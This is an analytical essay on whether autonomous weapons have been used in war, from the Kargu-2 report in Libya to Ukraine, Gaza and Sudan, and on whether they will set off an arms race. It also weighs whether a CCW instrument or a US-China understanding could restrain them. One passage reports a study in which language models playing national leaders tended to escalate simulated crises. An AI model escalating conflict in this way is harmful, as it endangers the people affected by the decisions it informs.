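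A UN panel's report on Libya contains the most famous claim that a machine has chosen its own targets in war. The claim concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with four rotors that dives into its target and explodes. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's retreating forces in 2020, and that users had programmed these systems to attack without a data link to an operator. If the Kargu-2s did attack in this mode, a human decided where and when to launch them, and the software chose whom or what to hit.

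The report does not establish that this happened. The word "or" leaves open which machines attacked the convoys, and a weapon programmed to work without a link may still have had one. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case published by the Red Cross, reprints an analysis from *The Verge* in which two experts disagree. Zachary Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" autonomous use, while Jack McDonald said nobody could tell. The analysis also says that Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties", but in the UN report those words describe the loss of air-defence systems.

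Turkish officials denied the claim. İsmail Demir, then head of the government's defence procurement agency, said Turkey could produce such a capability but that humans controlled the drone's approach to its target, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, said an operator presses a button and can still cancel the attack, the EurAsian Times reported. Both men had an interest in denying the claim. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* treated the use of autonomous weapons there as a fact, which goes further than the evidence.

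In Ukraine, autonomy usually covers only the end of a drone's flight. A pilot finds a vehicle through the drone's camera and locks on to it, and software then steers the drone the rest of the way, even if jamming cuts the link. Because a human has chosen the target, this isn't an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. Some Ukrainian systems may go further. In 2023 the developers of a drone called the Saker Scout told *New Scientist* that it had found and attacked targets without human help, on a small scale. The developers have a commercial interest in making this claim, because they sell drones to an army that faces heavy jamming.

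The best-known software used in Gaza is Lavender, which is not itself a weapon. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that the program had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the magazine's sources, officers sometimes spent about twenty seconds on a name before approving an attack, which other people then carried out. The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants and said that its analysts checked each target. In both accounts a human made the final decision, although twenty seconds is hardly enough time to make it properly.

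All sides in Sudan's civil war have killed many civilians with armed drones, including Turkish, Iranian and Chinese models, according to Drone Wars UK. There seems to be no good public evidence that any of these drones chose their own targets, so the war shows that armed drones have spread, but not yet that autonomous weapons have.

These cases show that machines which might be used as autonomous weapons against people are on sale, but not that such weapons have spread widely. In June 2025 STM exported the Kargu for the second time, and OECD's *AI-Powered KARGU Drones Deployed and Exported for Lethal Military Use* (2025) classed the event as a hazard because no specific harm had been reported. Outsiders can't easily tell how a buyer uses the drone because, as Kallenborn observed, a Kargu-2 attacking autonomously looks exactly like one under manual control.

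Autonomy might also remove some of the obstacles on which the Gillis based their case. A drone that finds its own target doesn't need a satellite link during the attack, and it needs fewer trained people to watch its video. States and groups that lack satellites and trained people would gain the most. Many of them may not bother, however, because a volunteer with a headset is cheap and makes better judgements than crude software. Jamming is the most likely reason for them to change their minds, but fibre-optic cable is another remedy for it. Ukraine also uses drones that trail such a cable, which jamming cannot disrupt, so a human can still choose the target.

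## Whether they set off an arms race and whether a ban could stop it

A government may want autonomous weapons even if nobody jams its drones, because it fears that a rival will have them first. Williams saw that fear in the Booz Allen Hamilton officials who urged the US military in 2008 not to let another power get ahead. In her 2011 essay, she also cited a Harvard report that other countries were "ably replicating the American experience" with robotic weapons, and concluded that "a fledgling arms race" had begun. But in an arms race, each side builds faster because the other is building. Copying alone doesn't show that this is happening, because countries copy any useful weapon.

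### Why rivals build

An arms race is harder to stop if being first brings a lasting advantage. The invented scores below rate how well each outcome suits one of two rival countries facing the same choice.

| What the country does | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 4 | 1 |
| Builds, if being first brings a lasting advantage | 5 | 2 |
| Builds, if the rival would soon catch up | 3 | 2 |

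If being first brings a lasting advantage, a country does better by building, whether or not its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both build and score 2, although both would have scored 4 if neither had built. A promise not to build is unreliable because each side gains by breaking it. If the rival would soon catch up, a country does better by building only if its rival builds too. Two such countries might race purely out of fear that the other will build, and a treaty that reassured both could stop them.

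The ban Williams proposes has a much better chance of working in the second situation. Autonomous weapons may fit that situation fairly well, since software spreads more easily than aircraft. But a general who expects to win a short war won't care that the enemy would have caught up in two years.

### Whether military spending amounts to a race

Paul Scharre, then director of studies at CNAS, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI did not meet the usual definition of an arms race. He took that definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, who defined an arms race as two or more countries increasing their military spending abnormally fast at the same time. The countries must have roughly comparable strength and closely connected foreign and defence policies, and the growth must come from their military competition rather than domestic politics.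 Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10%, with possible highs of 20 or 25%.

Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions about rivalry but not the one about spending. He cited an estimate that US military research on AI cost $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. He added that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and not a weapon. Williams's claim was about weapons, so this last point doesn't affect it. The $5 billion figure is also a poor test of her claim, because it covers many kinds of AI research and leaves out the cost of buying drones.

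The US defence budget has grown much faster since then, according to the Department of War's *Overview* (2026), the official summary of the 2027 request. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's second name for the Department of Defense.)

| US fiscal year | Defence budget, $ billion | Change from 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 861.9 | |
| 2026 | 1,009.1 | +17% on 2025 |
| 2027, full request | 1,450.0 | +44% on 2026 |
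| 2027, without a reconciliation bill | 1,100.0 | +9% on 2026 |

These figures are not adjusted for inflation, but the 2026 rise still exceeds Wallace's 10%, and the full 2027 request far exceeds his upper figure. Nearly all the 2026 rise came from a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The ordinary budget grew by only 1%. The extra money has been slow to reach factories. Almost a year after the bill passed, the department had committed just half of it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

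Congress is unlikely to approve the full request for 2027, which assumes another reconciliation bill worth $350 billion. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). Senator Chris Coons expected a total closer to $1 trillion, which would mean almost no growth (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

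The reason for the budget's growth also matters, because growth that pays for operations in Venezuela and Iran would not count as a race with China under Wallace's definition. The administration wants to deter China, but the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) allots $113 billion of the $350 billion to the defence industry and $47 billion to munitions. Rogers thought any smaller bill would have to cover the budget shortfall left by the operations in Venezuela and Iran.

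China's government announced a 7.2% rise in its military budget for 2025, the same as in each of the two previous years. That is faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold for a race. Russia's spending rose by 38% in 2024, by SIPRI's estimate, mainly because of its war in Ukraine. On these figures the three powers don't meet Wallace's definition. The United States would pass his threshold easily if Congress approved the whole request, but an arms race involves at least two countries.

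### Spending on autonomous weapons

An arms race in one kind of weapon may not show up in total military spending, since a government can pay for drones by buying fewer tanks. *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, suggested sacrificing some of the most sophisticated weapons for "low-cost autonomous weapons" if the reconciliation bill failed.

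The 2027 request includes $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, or 3.7% of the total. Most of it would go through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, whose budget would grow from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That is about 240 times as much, but it probably exaggerates the growth. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings "all unmanned efforts" together for the first time, so some of the money may replace what other offices were already spending. The request also covers drones with human operators.

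Without the reconciliation bill, only $14.8 billion of the $54.0 billion request would remain. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion in reconciliation money in October. The following month, senators proposed $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the new group, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

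Competition with China did help to start this effort, but the work did not move at the pace of an arms race. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of cheap drones to counter China. By 2025 it was behind schedule and had no steady funding, and the Pentagon folded it into the new group late that year, according to Defense One (2026).

China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, and Russia created a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems the same year. Neither government publishes what it spends on autonomous weapons, so outsiders cannot calculate whether that spending is growing abnormally fast. The evidence suggests that a race in uncrewed weapons generally is in its early stages, but Williams's prediction of a race in autonomous weapons, though plausible, is unproven.

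### Competing on speed

Scharre thought the competition could do harm. He described it as a security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make others less safe. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". If both sides remove humans from decisions so that they can keep up with each other, both may lose control over the fighting without gaining an advantage. Scharre called this an "arms race in speed". Such a race could happen without a large increase in spending, and the idea resembles Williams's argument about military necessity.

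Haste can also lead armies to field weapons before they are safe. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The pressure came from a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the case doesn't show that an arms race would cause such haste.

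Scharre advised governments not to claim that there is an "AI arms race", because such claims may encourage rivals to cut corners. Williams's warnings might add slightly to that pressure, but generals already have other ways of learning what their rivals are building.

### When two swarms meet

Williams's claim that nobody could predict a battle between two swarms has a parallel in online bookselling. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers on Amazon asking absurd prices for a book about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round raised the prices by about 27%, and one of them passed $23 million before anybody stepped in. Anyone who knew both rules could easily have predicted this, but each seller presumably knew only its own. The programs controlling the jets in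 Williams's example would be secret too.

Financial markets have had similar trouble. Scharre points out that automated trading has contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices swing sharply within moments. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. No authority can halt a battle between two countries like this, so the countries would have to agree on limits themselves.

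Still, Williams's claim is too strong. Generals can't reliably predict battles between humans either, and engineers can limit a swarm in ways that hold whatever the enemy does, such as giving its drones batteries that last only forty minutes. Software that confines the drones to one patch of sea is a weaker limit, because it may fail or an enemy may hack it.

A battle between swarms could lead to nuclear war if one side's swarm destroyed radars, command posts or submarines that the other side's nuclear forces depend on. Somebody would still have to order the use of nuclear weapons, but leaders who expected to lose those forces might use them first. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement makes it less likely that a machine would launch the missiles, but it does not relieve the pressure on leaders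 to use their nuclear forces before losing them.

In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Michael Horowitz argues that fast autonomous weapons could make a crisis more dangerous, because a government that fears losing quickly has a reason to strike first. Rivals also cannot easily judge each other's weapons when the important part is software, so they may assume the worst. But armies want to control their own forces, so they have a reason not to hand decisions to machines they don't trust.

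*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame at RAND, an American research organisation, that produced the kind of accident Williams fears. Players represented the United States, its allies and its opponents in a future conflict in Asia, and the speed of their autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody had intended. To show resolve, some players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. One game can show how such an accident might happen, but not how likely it is.

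Newer experiments have mostly put language models in the role of governments. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, found that all five models they tested tended to escalate simulated crises. Those models are now old, and they were playing national leaders, so the results are weak evidence of how the software in a swarm would behave.

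Autonomous weapons could also prevent a war by convincing an enemy that an attack would fail. The Department of War calls this "deterrence by denial" and describes it as its strategy towards China in the western Pacific. Cheap drone swarms suit this strategy because they could sink landing ships in the Taiwan Strait without putting many American or Taiwanese crews in danger. But China's leaders would have to believe that the swarms worked, so the swarms couldn't be kept secret. Many drones that can sink ships in the strait could also attack them in port, so China might mistake defensive preparations for offensive ones.

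Swarms might make a planned invasion less likely but an accidental war more likely. Williams considers only the risk of accidental war, which matters most where rival forces already operate close together.

### A treaty without the major powers

Williams's model for a ban is the landmine treaty. In May 1996 the members of the CCW, the UN weapons convention that decides by consensus, tightened the rules on mines but did not ban them. That October Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban outside the CCW and sign it by the end of 1997. In December 1997, 122 states signed. The United States, Russia and China have never joined.

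Critics of a ban expect the same three powers to stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, so the treaty would mainly restrain countries that were not in the arms race. Supporters reply that the landmine ban also changed the behaviour of countries that did not join it. The open trade in anti-personnel mines almost ended, and the United States hardly used them for decades. But Russia has laid them on a huge scale in Ukraine, and the United States agreed to supply some to Ukraine in 2024.

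The second objection is that landmines were easier for armies to give up than autonomous weapons would be. This objection grew stronger in 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they would leave the landmine treaty, and Ukraine moved to suspend its obligations. These governments had accepted the ban in peacetime and changed their minds when mines looked useful again. A ban on a more useful weapon would be harder to maintain. Norway also borders Russia but chose to stay in the treaty, so a threatening neighbour alone does not make a country leave.

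A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to check than the mine ban. People can find and count mines, but an operator may be able to make a drone autonomous by changing a setting. Campaigners tracked compliance with the mine ban in the *Landmine Monitor Report*, a thousand-page annual survey of which Williams was senior editor from 1999 to 2004, according to the biographical note to her essay. They could track sales of autonomous weapons in much the same way, but they could not see a drone's settings.

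A treaty could instead require armies to record who chose each target and to produce the records after a disputed attack. This would catch some careless governments. A government determined to cheat could forge its records, and would be most tempted to if it expected a lasting advantage over its rivals.

A treaty without the major powers would therefore do more to slow the spread of autonomous weapons than to stop a race between those powers. Countries that make and export drones would have to stop selling the banned kinds if they joined, but the United States, China and Russia would remain free to compete.

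### What governments agreed in November 2026

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what should follow years of discussion. They agreed to begin "the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some governments had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). He said the work should establish which weapons governments can forbid under the laws of war and which they can regulate.

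The parties did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding. Nearly 100 countries wanted negotiations on a binding ban on weapons that can kill without a human giving the final order, according to a Swissinfo report quoted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The United States and others opposed a mandate for such negotiations, and Russia was also reluctant to accept binding limits. Switzerland's foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch was also disappointed.

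Because the CCW works by consensus, a single government can still block the instrument at the end of the two years. The countries that want a binding treaty could then negotiate one outside the CCW, as Canada led others to do for landmines. Nearly 100 countries would be enough to start, but those most able to compete in an arms race would probably not join.

The United States and China also discussed military AI directly that month, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails"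 without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control".

An understanding between these two governments could do more to slow a race than a treaty that neither joins. But the reported wording leaves open what counts as involvement. A commander who launches a swarm and lets it choose its own targets has been involved in the decision to attack, so both countries could keep the promise and still build the weapons Williams wants to ban.
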